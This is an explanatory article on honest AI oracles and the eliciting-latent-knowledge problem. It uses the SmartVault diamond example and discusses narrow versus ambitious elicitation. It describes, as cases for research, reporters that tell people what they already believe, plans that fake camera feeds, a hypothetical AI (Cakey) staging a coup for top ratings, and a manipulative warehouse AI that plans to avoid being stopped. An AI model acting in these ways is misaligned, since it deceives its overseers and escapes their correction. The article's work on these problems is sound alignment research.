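# Honest oracles: AI that answers truthfully without pursuing goals, and its relation to eliciting latent knowledge

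## What an honest oracle is

An honest oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions with its best estimate of the truth and does not choose its answers for the effects they will have. Researchers have discussed such systems for well over a decade as a cautious way to use very capable AI. For example, a person might ask whether a compound is toxic or a bridge will hold. The system only answers the question, and people decide what to do with the answer.

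The arrangement depends on truthful answers, but a capable system may know things that the people asking cannot check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem in a report for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions. A model here is a program shaped by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large number of values inside the program until its outputs on a set of examples score well. Developers choose the examples and the scoring but don't write the rule that the finished program follows, so they have to find out afterwards what that rule is.

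### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs into types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. A tool is software that isn't designed to behave in a goal-directed way.

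Small versions of all four already exist. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator. A member of the reading group proposed the industrial robot as a genie and the automated trading system, which buys and sells without asking anyone, as a sovereign. An example of a tool is mapping software that scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it.

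The distinction between oracles and genies is loose. The same reader put GPS driving assistants among the genies, though they differ little from the mapping software. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats oracles as a subtype of genie. Bostrom held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so the choice between them affects how people keep control but has little effect on what the system could ultimately do. For instance, people who plan to cut a genie off from the physical world may do better to ask an oracle for a blueprint and build from it themselves.

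Bostrom defines an oracle only by its outputs. An oracle in his sense could be a tool with no agency, or a rational agent that can act only by answering questions. Such an agent might choose every answer to push its questioners towards some outcome. The word "honest" is meant to exclude this behaviour, and it needs its own definition.

### Honesty and truthfulness

In everyday speech "honest" and "truthful" are near enough the same word. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give them separate definitions. Take a question about some variable Y, such as whether the sun was shining at noon, and a system that answers y. The answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y under the system's own model of the world, given what the system observes:

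P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

Here o stands for the observations and P for the system's own probabilities. The answer is truthful if it matches the actual state of the sky, but its honesty depends only on whether it matches what the system believes.

Friedl and colleagues use a weather reporter as their running example. This AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and people then ask it about the weather, including sunshine, which none of the instruments record. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the measurements are 22°C, no rain and a light wind, and that the system's model assigns an 80% probability to sunshine and 20% to cloud. If the system answers "sunny" and the sky is in fact overcast, its answer is honest but wrong.

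A second weather reporter has the same report and the same probabilities but answers "overcast", perhaps because its training happened to reward gloomy forecasts. Its answer is dishonest, even though it is true by luck. If the 80% is accurate, the honest reporter will be right on about 80 of a hundred such days and the second on about 20, though the second may look better on any single day.

An honest answer can be wrong because the speaker has poor information or a poor model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees who say what they believe. One referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate, so he sometimes repeats their mistakes, and nobody in his position could do better. Another referee's linesmen give perfect reports, but he wrongly believes they have taken bribes, so he discounts what they tell him and disallows a valid goal.

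Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system's observations determine the true value of Y, and the system is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof covers almost all environments in a class where the system's answer affects only its reward. An oracle whose forecasts people act on may well fall outside that class. When the evidence doesn't settle the answer, no training can make a system truthful, but a system of any ability can still be honest, which is a good reason to ask for honesty. However, a system that knew nothing could honestly report its ignorance and be useless, so Friedl and colleagues define ELK as requiring capability as well as honesty.

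Their definition applies to single assertions. A system that assigns 60% to sun, 20% to rain and 20% to fog answers honestly when it says "sunny", although the listener never hears about the other 40%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a question-answering system called Scientist AI that reports probabilities instead. The paper calls the system honest if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the things it rates at 80% turn out true, and non-strategic, meaning that they depend only on the data and the starting assumptions, not on any preference about what happens after the answer. A system that is honest in this sense can still make mistakes too.

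The demand for non-strategic answers roughly matches a standard from Friedl and colleagues, who count a system as honest only if all its answers are honest under every change of circumstances that the environment allows. A system that reported its beliefs only while doing so suited some plan would fail this standard, even when all its answers so far had been honest.

The "latent" in ELK refers to latent variables, which are facts that the questioner cannot observe directly. Whether a variable is latent depends on who is looking. Astronomers worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist, but Neptune stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. An AI system may be able to observe more than its questioner, or to infer more from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that measures its surroundings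 with laser pulses and streams the raw readings to its operator. The operator has the same readings as the drone, but only the drone's software can work out the size and shape of objects from them.

This limits what training can do. The weather reporter's trainers can check its answers about temperature against the thermometer, but they have nothing to check its answers about sunshine against. Their scores for those answers therefore cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

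### Goals as a matter of degree

An honest oracle also does not pursue goals, though goal pursuit is a matter of degree. Agency is the degree to which a system reliably brings about particular outcomes despite chance or opposition. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a thermostat and a chess engine as examples. A thermostat turns on the heating if an open window cools the room, but a stuck valve is enough to keep it from reaching its target temperature. A chess engine plans many moves ahead and reaches checkmate against an opponent trying to prevent it. Chatbots have become more agentic over time. Early ones responded to a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects.

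According to an old objection, software cannot have goals, and the goal always belongs to the person using it. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers. For AI agents, he thinks it is increasingly useful to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system by its goals and beliefs because that description predicts what it will do. This allows us to talk about a system's goals without deciding whether anything is going on in its mind.

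A system's behaviour can also provide evidence of agency. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for a system that reliably produces an outcome that would almost never occur without an aim. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions about company shares and gets 50 of them wrong. If some errors help a particular investor and others hurt them, nothing suggests an aim. If all 50 help that investor, and an unaimed error is equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of this happening without an aim is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a thousand million million. But a slant in the training data could produce the same pattern without any aim, so the result would justify an investigation but would not prove intent.

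A good oracle hits a narrow target, because very few of the possible replies to a hard question are correct. Whether this makes it an agent depends on the kind of target. An oracle can be extremely good at answering questions without steering anything if it selects replies for their accuracy as descriptions. But if it selects them for what happens after somebody reads them, it is acting on the world through its readers.

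The same line separates predicting an agent from being one, a distinction on which Bengio and colleagues base their proposal. To predict what a burglar who has been watching a house will do tonight, a system has to represent what he is after, how patient he is and what he would tell a suspicious neighbour. It can do this without adopting any of his aims. But it would be pursuing a goal of its own if it answered "he will stay at home" in order to get the door left unlocked. According to Bengio and colleagues, an honest predictor can even forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as it does not choose the answers for those effects.

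### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate ELK with a story about a diamond kept in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they train an AI to do it.

The main part of this AI is a predictor. Given what the camera has recorded so far and a possible sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will record if the AI carries out those actions. People look at these forecasts and judge whether the outcomes are good. The AI then searches many action sequences for one whose forecast people would approve of, and executes it.

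The weakness is that people judge the picture. Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, but others lose it while leaving the picture unchanged, for example by putting a fake on the pedestal or tampering with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, and the owners reward the system because they still see a diamond. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get around any fixed set of sensors, and because they think it is unstable to have to add sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

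Researchers look for the missing information inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because somebody is about to tamper with the camera, then information about the tampering must be somewhere in the computation that produced the forecast. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Friedl and colleagues point out that no agreed philosophical account of knowledge covers AI systems, but the SmartVault example requires only this modest sense of the word.

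So the owners add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes simple enough that people can be sure what happened, and hope it will keep answering correctly in scenes that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain questions like the one about the diamond, and call this the "narrow" version.

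This training could produce two very different reporters. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is, checks which human description they fall under, and gives that as its answer, regardless of what the camera shows.

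The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video, including the predicted part, and the list of actions. It doesn't use what the predictor has worked out about the room. If a person would think the diamond was safe, it answers "yes".

### The two reporters in numbers

These reporters can give the same answers at first and different answers later. Suppose the owners train the reporter on 1,000 scenes that they can check. Some contain thefts, and some contain tampering so clumsy that anyone can spot it. In every scene, a person would correctly conclude what happened, so both reporters answer all 1,000 questions correctly.

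The vault then goes into service, controlled by a stronger AI. In 10 of the next 100 scenes, the diamond is gone and no viewer could notice the tampering.

| | 1,000 training scenes | 90 later scenes without hidden tampering | 10 later scenes with hidden tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 correct | 90 correct | 10 correct |
| Human simulator | 1,000 correct | 90 correct | 0 correct |

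The training scores give the owners no reason to prefer either reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find, and they consider that uncertainty reason enough to distrust the method. Errors in the labels can make training favour the wrong reporter. If people mislabelled 5 of the 1,000 training scenes because something on the video fooled them, the human simulator would reproduce all five mistakes and score 1,000, while the direct translator would score 995.

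Grading answers about the later scenes would not help the owners either. They would grade from the same video, which appears to show the diamond in place, so they would give the human simulator 100 out of 100 and the direct translator 90. Training on those grades would push the reporter towards telling people what they already think.

The figure could also rise above 10 in 100. The SmartVault AI searches for plans that people will approve of, and if a human simulator answers their questions, a plan that fakes the picture will pass both the questioning and the viewing. If faking a picture is easier than stopping a thief, the search will turn up more such plans over time. A direct translator would answer "no", and the owners could reject the plan on that answer alone, without understanding how the trick worked.

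The direct translator's perfect score assumes that the predictor understood the tampering in all 10 scenes. If a trick fooled the predictor too, the direct translator would answer "yes", which would be honest but wrong, like the weather reporter's "sunny".

### Honesty without goals, and goals without honesty

Nothing in the example gives the human simulator a goal. It computes what a viewer would believe and outputs the result, and it would return the same answer if nobody ever acted on it. Yet it is dishonest by the definition of Friedl and colleagues if the predictor and the reporter count as a single system, because the system's own model makes it most probable that the diamond is gone, while its answer is that the diamond is there. Lying, as most people use the word, requires an intention to deceive, which this system lacks, but the owners still lose the diamond.

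Ordinary language models can go wrong in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you break a mirror. The same model might well call this a superstition if asked directly whether it was true. The model needs no motive to give the false answer, because it was trained to predict how text continues, and a lot of text about broken mirrors continues with bad luck.

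An agent with a goal can also be honest. Friedl and colleagues imagine a referee who earns a reward for each correct call, with an infallible video check of every call after the match. His goal is the reward, and the best way to get it is to always say what he thinks is most likely.

An argument that a system has no goals therefore rules out one cause of misleading answers, that the system picks them for their effects, but it does not rule out a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues write that their results, including a proof that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, apply to non-agentic systems, and they name Scientist AI as an example. Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI to have no goals, acknowledge that it only partly addresses the ELK problem. The builders of an honest oracle have to show that it does not choose answers for their effects and, separately,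 that its answers match what it has worked out.

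## Narrow and ambitious elicitation

It is easy to ask whether a diamond is in a room, because everyone understands the question and anybody who knew what had happened would know the answer. A capable model may also work out things that are much harder to ask about, such as whether an advertisement is slowly changing what a person wants. Christiano and colleagues limit their narrow version of ELK to the easy questions and mention a "more ambitious version" only in passing.

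The restriction comes from the research method, which is a game with two roles. A builder proposes a method for training an honest reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a possible situation in which the method would produce a dishonest one. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something else. The players need to agree on who has won each round, so the breaker can't win with a case that reasonable people could argue about.

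### What the breaker has to show

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a plain failure when the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong.

A model understands a question well enough if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that helps clarify what the words mean. For example, if it can predict how people talk about diamonds, fakes and empty rooms, it can interpret "Is the diamond still in the room?"

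An answer is usually unambiguously wrong only if the question concerns something concrete and the situation is a central example of it. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a central example of robbery. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years is not, so the breaker can't win a round with that scenario.

The clearest sign that a model's answer contradicts its latent knowledge is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event didn't happen. For instance, it might predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal, then answer that the real diamond hasn't moved.

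Under these conditions, many errors do not count as failures. A model that never learned what "diamond" means cannot fail in this sense, and a reporter does not fail if it calls the diamond safe because the thief's trick also fooled the predictor.

The conditions do not require people to understand how the event came about. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, made this point in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's December 2021 post announcing the work. A robber might use technology that no AI could explain to the owners with reasonable effort. The question would still be narrow because the owners understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone. Her co-author Mark Xu added that a question is narrow if the state of the world always settles it, even if people could never observe anything that revealed the answer.

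A reader, Ramana Kumar, doubted that an answer could be unambiguous in the world yet ambiguous given every possible observation. One of the authors replied with a thought experiment. If we imagine a toy universe and know exactly which of its features lead its inhabitants to believe in diamonds, we can say whether those features are present in some room, even if the inhabitants could never find out. The reply works for diamonds, since a diamond on the seabed has a definite location whether or not anybody can reach it. The same author conceded that they had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" and relied on finding cases where it was easy to agree.

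### When a model counts as knowing

"Knowing" is the hardest of these conditions to pin down, and Christiano and colleagues do not define it formally. Instead they list seven signs which, taken together, strongly suggest that a model gave answer A to a question while knowing that another answer, A′, was better:

- The question is plainly about something in the real world, which they call Z.
- A and A′ are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty.
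- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand those effects.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where people could work out Z for themselves, if training rewarded it for that.
- Z matters to the model's original task, so the best output would be quite different if Z were different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model does better at its task because of this.
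- In the particular case at hand, the same feature helps the model to do better than it would have done if A had been the right answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the later signs work. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor correctly predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The fake's glint in the afternoon sun differs too slightly for a viewer to notice, and the predictor gives a 90% probability to that glint appearing on the video. Training penalises the predictor by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what the camera then showed. The glint appears, so the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the real diamond had stayed in place, that glint would not have appeared, and the penalty for the same forecast would have been −ln 0.1, or about 2.30.

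The forecast therefore scores well only because the diamond is gone, and the predictor made that forecast because part of its computation tracked the swap. If the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room, it is hard to argue that the model didn't know the diamond was gone.

Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might invent a case with all seven signs in which the model did not really know. The builder and the breaker would then have to debate the case, with the final decision left to human judgment. The researchers thought this was good enough for the time being, because every method they had examined failed in cases where nobody would dispute that the model knew.

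Friedl and colleagues later gave the formal definition of honesty based on the most probable answer. It is stricter about small errors than narrow elicitation is. Suppose a weather reporter's best estimate of the noon temperature is 22°C, give or take three degrees, and it says 21°C. The answer is dishonest by the formal definition, but it would not count as a failure of narrow elicitation, because the two temperatures differ by less than the uncertainty.

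### Normal for the usual reason

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues define narrow elicitation as getting answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking and have only one right answer for anybody who knows the facts. They exclude questions whose answers depend on a vague definition, and they do not ask the AI to explain new concepts. If people have no way to ask about some important events, a narrow reporter may attribute those events to chance.

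They decide which questions matter by looking at causes. Suppose an AI predicts a future in which the cameras show healthy people going about their lives. A viewer will assume that the AI kept people safe, so they carried on living normally, and a working camera recorded them. But the same video could have other causes. It might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a film. The figures on the screen might be automata, or actors trained to look happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

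In each of these other histories, someone had to do extra work to make the picture look right. A film held up to the camera could show anything, and it shows people having breakfast only because someone chose that film. In the ordinary history, the woman on camera looks the same today as she did yesterday because she is the same woman, and nobody has to arrange it.

A narrow reporter has to indicate whether things look normal for the usual reason or because something arranged them to look that way, but it doesn't have to describe the arrangement. If a kidnapper has replaced a woman with a double, Christiano and colleagues would even accept the explanation that the double resembles her by chance. That explanation is wrong about why the two look alike, but it does tell people that the woman they see is not the one who was there yesterday.

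### The border cases

Four borderline cases show the limits of this test. Christiano and colleagues think a training method can be worth taking seriously even if it gets these cases wrong, but they describe how they would want it to handle them.

In the first case, an AI might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. If somebody asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, it should still say yes. People explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 by saying that it is the same chair, and the AI's different way of representing the world does not make that explanation wrong.

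Suppose that someone took the chair away at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. The reporter must not say that it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it. This holds even if the intruder replaced the chair one small piece at a time. People might then disagree about whether it was still "the same chair", as philosophers disagree about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. The reporter may take either side, but it must not say that the chair looks the same because nobody touched it.

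One event can raise both a vague question and a clear one. The Alignment Research Center discussion similarly favors asking which properties of a situation are ambiguous over sorting whole situations into those people understand and those they don't.

In the miasma case, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it wrongly blame miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to teach them about germs. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way the questioners can explain such a pattern, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the outbreaks people describe this way do have a real cause. If a poisoner used the guest list to poison all ten, the reporter should not blame miasma, although the pattern of illness would look the same. Christiano and colleagues treat this case as fuzzier than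 the chair example and would never accept it as proof that a method had failed, because the idea of miasma is too vague to support definite statements.

In another case, a man named Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because a machine nudged one of his neurons. A narrow reporter may say that the choice was random, because Alice had no better explanation in mind and the machine is just another detail of brain chemistry she doesn't know about. Then she asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. She assumes that he learned it at school. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain and installed a machine that computes the answer and makes him say it, the reporter must not agree that he answered from what he learned there. The machines matter to a narrow reporter only if they replace a process that people already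 use to explain what Bob says.

In the last case, an AI has built a strawberry from scratch on a plate. The reporter has to get the strawberry's history right, but it does not have to settle whether the object is "really" a strawberry, since nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms qualify. Unlike most strawberries, this one did not come from a line of plants going back to before the AI did anything strange. The reporter might say that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond people's understanding happened, but it must not say that somebody picked the strawberry.

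### How firm the limit is

Charlie Steiner, another reader, argued that facts such as "it is the same diamond" depend partly on how people think about diamonds, not only on the diamond itself. He said that trouble will follow if anything is searching for cases where the details of that thinking matter. The SmartVault AI searches a great many plans for ones that people will approve, regardless of whether the approval rests on a clear case or a doubtful one.

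A co-author replied that they were only asking for an AI that avoids unambiguously bad answers. An answer is probably acceptable if some way of presenting the facts would lead a person to agree with it for good reasons. This keeps the definition consistent, but it doesn't remove Steiner's worry. He answered that people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and that a search could push plans towards the cases where they do. A plan might then be accepted because somebody could defend each answer about it individually. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how much people have to rely on doubtful cases.

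*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a related difficulty for ontology identification, which means matching a model's concepts to human ones, when it is done automatically from a limited set of examples. The trainers deliberately include only answers to objective questions. But people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and how they revise them may depend on their values. If a reporter trained on those examples handled the new cases correctly, and if that required an understanding of human values, it is unclear where the information about values came from. One reader of the post answered that it came from assuming a true boundary between the cases where the answer is yes and those where it is no.

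That assumption is reasonable for the diamond, since nobody's values affect whether it is in the room, but much less reasonable for a manufactured strawberry. Narrow elicitation avoids the puzzle only as long as people stick to questions like the one about the diamond.

### What an ambitious reporter would add

Christiano and colleagues never define the ambitious version of ELK. They use the phrase in an appendix on subtle manipulation, and readers must reconstruct any fuller account from that passage and from what they exclude elsewhere.

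Their example of manipulation is a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world chose it for its long-term effect on one viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. If he looks back, he finds nothing wrong, because all he did was watch an advertisement and later change his mind.

A narrow reporter would not have to warn the viewer. He never had an explanation for why he saw that advertisement rather than another, so his case resembles Alice's random number more than her question about France. Narrow elicitation separates causes people understand from everything else, which includes both random noise and clever plans that work for reasons people cannot follow. An ambitious reporter would tell him that something he wouldn't approve of had influenced his decision.

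It would also have to deal with matters that people lack the concepts to understand. In the miasma case, that would mean explaining viruses. Christiano and colleagues give a more distant example, in which judging whether an alien form of life has moral value might require ideas that nobody has yet had.

Ambitious elicitation would also have to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar situations. Earlier researchers on ontology identification often aimed for this because they wanted a translation that would still hold after an AI had changed the world in complicated ways. Christiano and colleagues set this aim aside. They also set aside "model splintering", the problem of carrying a goal over from one way of describing the world to another, which they call the other half of ontology identification.

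Together, these remarks suggest a reporter that would disclose anything relevant the model knew and help people understand it where they couldn't have asked. Even this reporter probably wouldn't judge outcomes. One author wrote in the Alignment Research Center discussion that ELK never tries to answer questions of the form "how good is this outcome?" A model may know what will happen and what people would say about it, but there may be no further fact to report about how good it is.

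Manipulation is hard to handle for a similar reason. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked why a scheme for blocking manipulation wouldn't also block a friend's good arguments. The reply was that if a person cannot decide whether a friend is being helpful or manipulative, or even define the difference, the methods in the ELK report are unlikely to make an AI draw the distinction. An ambitious reporter would therefore need both the facts about who influenced whom and some standard for which influences a person would accept.

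Christiano and colleagues thought the training methods they had explored probably could not produce such a reporter. Those methods try to match concepts people already have to whatever the predictor uses in their place, so they are of little use where people have no concept. The researchers hoped to protect people from subtle manipulation without relying on the reporter to reveal it.

### Narrow answers from any model

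The ELK report combines narrow questions with a very demanding standard for answering them, so "narrow" doesn't mean that the overall ambition is modest. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the "worst case", meaning however training had shaped the model internally.

Whether elicitation is narrow or ambitious is a separate question from whether the method works on other models. Suppose researchers find that a single unit in one particular network is active whenever there is a diamond in the scene. Reading the answer off that unit is narrow elicitation, but the next network may not have such a unit. Getting one particular chatbot to reveal any subtle manipulation in its conversations would be ambitious elicitation, even without any claim about other models.

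The report's formal statement of the problem starts with a model M that developers would have trained anyway. M's loss, written ℒ(M), measures how badly it does its original task. A solution is a modified model, M⁺, and a way of training it with roughly as much computation as M. M⁺ must run about as fast as M, and ℒ(M⁺) must be close to ℒ(M) when nobody is asking questions. When asked a question, M⁺ must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than some other answer.

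The limits on cost exist because developers would have an incentive to use the ordinary model if an honest one were much slower or more expensive.

The method must satisfy these requirements for every M. It fails if the breaker can describe one coherent way for a predictor to work, however unlikely, in which the method yields a dishonest reporter. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that worked on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also expected the standard to speed up research, since they could test many proposals on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

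When the Alignment Research Center invited others to work on the problem, it kept to the narrow goal, which it described as honest answers to "straightforward" questions with unambiguous right answers. In one round of its prize competition, held in January and February 2022, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

### Reporters and oracles compared

Christiano and colleagues do not discuss honest oracles, and they list the definition of honesty among the problems they set aside. Still, the definitions are clear enough to compare. The table shows what each system would have to do if somebody built it.

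| | Narrow reporter | Ambitious reporter | Honest oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | Those people already understand, with an answer that would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening | Also subtle manipulation, unfamiliar situations and facts that need new concepts | Any question on which the system can form an estimate |
| Can the underlying model have goals? | Yes | Yes | Not goals that affect its choice of answers |
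| Guarantee | It never gives an answer that the model unambiguously knows to be worse than another | The same, extended to the harder questions; nobody has stated it exactly | Each answer is the system's best estimate, and it does not select answers for their effects |

The miasma case shows that a reporter and an oracle can properly give different answers to the same question. If people ask whether miasma made the guests ill, a narrow reporter says yes, because it translates its knowledge of the virus into the closest thing they believe in. An honest oracle that took the question literally would say that bad air almost certainly didn't contribute to the illness. An ambitious reporter would be closer to the oracle, because it could explain what people had been calling miasma.

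The second row of the table follows because a reporter is an extra output on a model that exists for some other purpose. Christiano and colleagues mostly discuss predictors, but they say the problem applies almost unchanged to agents that learn by trial and error, and to anything else that has gained knowledge through the same kind of training.

Even a perfect ambitious reporter does not change the goals of the AI it reports on. For example, an AI that runs a chain of warehouses and tries to maximise deliveries might send the staff manipulative messages. If a manager asks whether the messages are manipulative, the reporter will answer yes and explain how, as an honest oracle with the same information would. But the AI will keep sending them until somebody makes it stop. If it has a plan to prevent that, the reporter will describe the plan to anyone who asks, but the AI may still carry it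 out.

Christiano and colleagues say that ELK leaves such problems open. They do not try to address the incentives of powerful optimisers, and they warn that even a complete plan built around ELK might produce an agent that behaves well in training but seeks power once deployed.

The "yes" in the table also doesn't mean that anyone knows how to build such a reporter. Training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to score well, which the ELK report calls a learned optimiser. The report is pessimistic about getting honest answers from these systems without further research. Most of it deals with a simpler case, in which the predictor only infers what the camera will show.

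Narrow elicitation also offers a weaker guarantee than an honest oracle. A narrow reporter may give any answer that is not unambiguously worse than another, and in borderline cases several answers qualify. For example, it could call the manufactured strawberry a strawberry or decline to. If the underlying model had a stake in the answer, it could choose whichever reply was more likely to get its plan approved and still meet the narrow standard. An honest oracle could not do this, because it does not choose answers for their effects, even when the question is vague.

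Removing the goals would close that gap but would not make the answers honest. Even when a predictor only draws inferences, a human simulator attached to it can meet all the conditions for a narrow failure by reporting that a stolen diamond is still in the room.

Christiano reached this case after considering a more alarming one, in which training produces a capable agent with aims of its own. He looked for ways to extract what such an agent knows without creating the agent, and found that the most obvious remaining obstacle was matching its concepts to human ones. He and his co-authors wrote that this obstacle might be half of what remained to be solved in ELK, or a twentieth.

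Astral Codex Ten gives a comic version of the same failure, in which a language model has learned to say whatever its questioner is most likely to believe. When he asks whether it is now completely honest, it says yes. When he asks for an important insight, it says that all problems are the fault of the people he already dislikes. It is useless to ask such a model whether it is honest. Christiano and colleagues ask about cameras and diamonds, and an outsider who knew the facts could at least tell that an answer to those questions was wrong.

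## Are narrow answers enough for safety?

A narrow reporter won't warn people about subtle manipulation or explain anything they have no concept of. Even so, Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares people to the diamond in the SmartVault. A guard can protect a diamond without knowing what its owner will eventually do with it. Similarly, if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hardest questions about what they want to their later selves. In a future that is going well, people are clearly alive and healthy. If it is hard to say whether they are still alive, something has already gone wrong, and nobody needs to settle the borderline case before rejecting that future.

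Mark Xu gave a related reason in the Alignment Research Center discussion. He said the world may become strange much faster than people can learn to understand it. Unambiguous answers would let people reward AI systems for keeping humans' immediate surroundings understandable, so that humans can go on thinking.

But a powerful AI must also choose between actions whose effects may last for centuries, and a narrow reporter can't determine which of those effects are good. Christiano and his co-authors therefore sketch a procedure that uses only narrow answers. It is a form of indirect normativity, which means setting a goal by describing how people would work out what they want, without specifying the result in advance.

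### The delegation procedure

Suppose Ann has an AI that predicts the consequences of its actions and answers narrow questions about them honestly. This evening it is deciding, among other things, whether to lock her front door. Ann will be slightly different tomorrow depending on which set of actions it takes.

1. Ann judges what happens to each possible Ann over the next 24 hours. She can ask whether that Ann has eaten, whether anybody has hurt her, and whether she really is Ann.
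2. She picks the person she would most like to decide next. This will usually be one of tomorrow's Anns, because she trusts people who are very like her. If she is about to die, or thinks somebody else would decide more wisely, she can pick another person.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, given the same chance to ask questions. It then predicts the next person's choice, and continues in this way for a long time.
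4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

If Ann must choose between two possible versions of herself who differ only in whether they have had dinner, she picks the one who has eaten. This choice has little to do with the far future. But after a thousand daily steps, the chain reaches an Ann who is nearly three years older and may have good opinions on matters that today's Ann doesn't understand.

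Christiano and colleagues leave many details open. Any action could lead to several different tomorrows, so Ann would be choosing between sets of possible people with different probabilities, and the next step would have to combine the preferences of everyone in the chosen set. They expect this to be possible but not straightforward. They also suggest that two AIs could help Ann by debating which delegate she should choose. Each AI would have to support its claims with the reporter's answers.

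The procedure is meant to produce a score that an AI can safely try to maximise. The ELK report illustrates the need with an imaginary AI called Cakey, which learns by baking cakes and receiving marks from 1 to 10 for taste. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces people to give its cakes 10 for ever. The researchers hope to obtain the knowledge Cakey would have gained, but without training Cakey. ELK would translate that knowledge into familiar facts, such as whether people are alive. Guided by a procedure like Ann's, people would use those facts to score predicted futures, then use the scores to train a different AI.

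In 2012, Christiano proposed an earlier form of indirect normativity that defined the goal as the output of an exact computation that would take far too long to run. In the Alignment Research Center discussion, Wei Dai asked about the change, and Christiano replied that an AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The old version also relied on hypothetical people who lived in circumstances very unlike real life and might reach bad conclusions. The new version relies on people living in the real world under the AI's protection.

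Wei Dai still saw two difficulties. The chain might lead to a world that the AI considers very unlikely and so has had no reason to learn to predict well. It is also unclear how the AI could get the last delegate's opinion about what Ann should do tonight, since the delegate would be busy with her own life. The AI could describe Ann's situation to a simulated copy of the delegate, but the copy would then know that she was not living in the real world.

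Christiano answered that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will actually exist, and that ideally each would judge only her own future. He acknowledged that this is not quite enough, because a later Ann may discover too late that the AI never gathered the resources she needs. Her verdict then has to influence decisions the AI made years earlier, which brings back part of Wei Dai's problem.

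### What the procedure assumes

The ELK report names four assumptions without which the procedure would not be reasonable:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems to do the basics, as present-day morality understands them, and otherwise wait until later generations have worked out what is good. Doing the basics must also be compatible with gathering resources.
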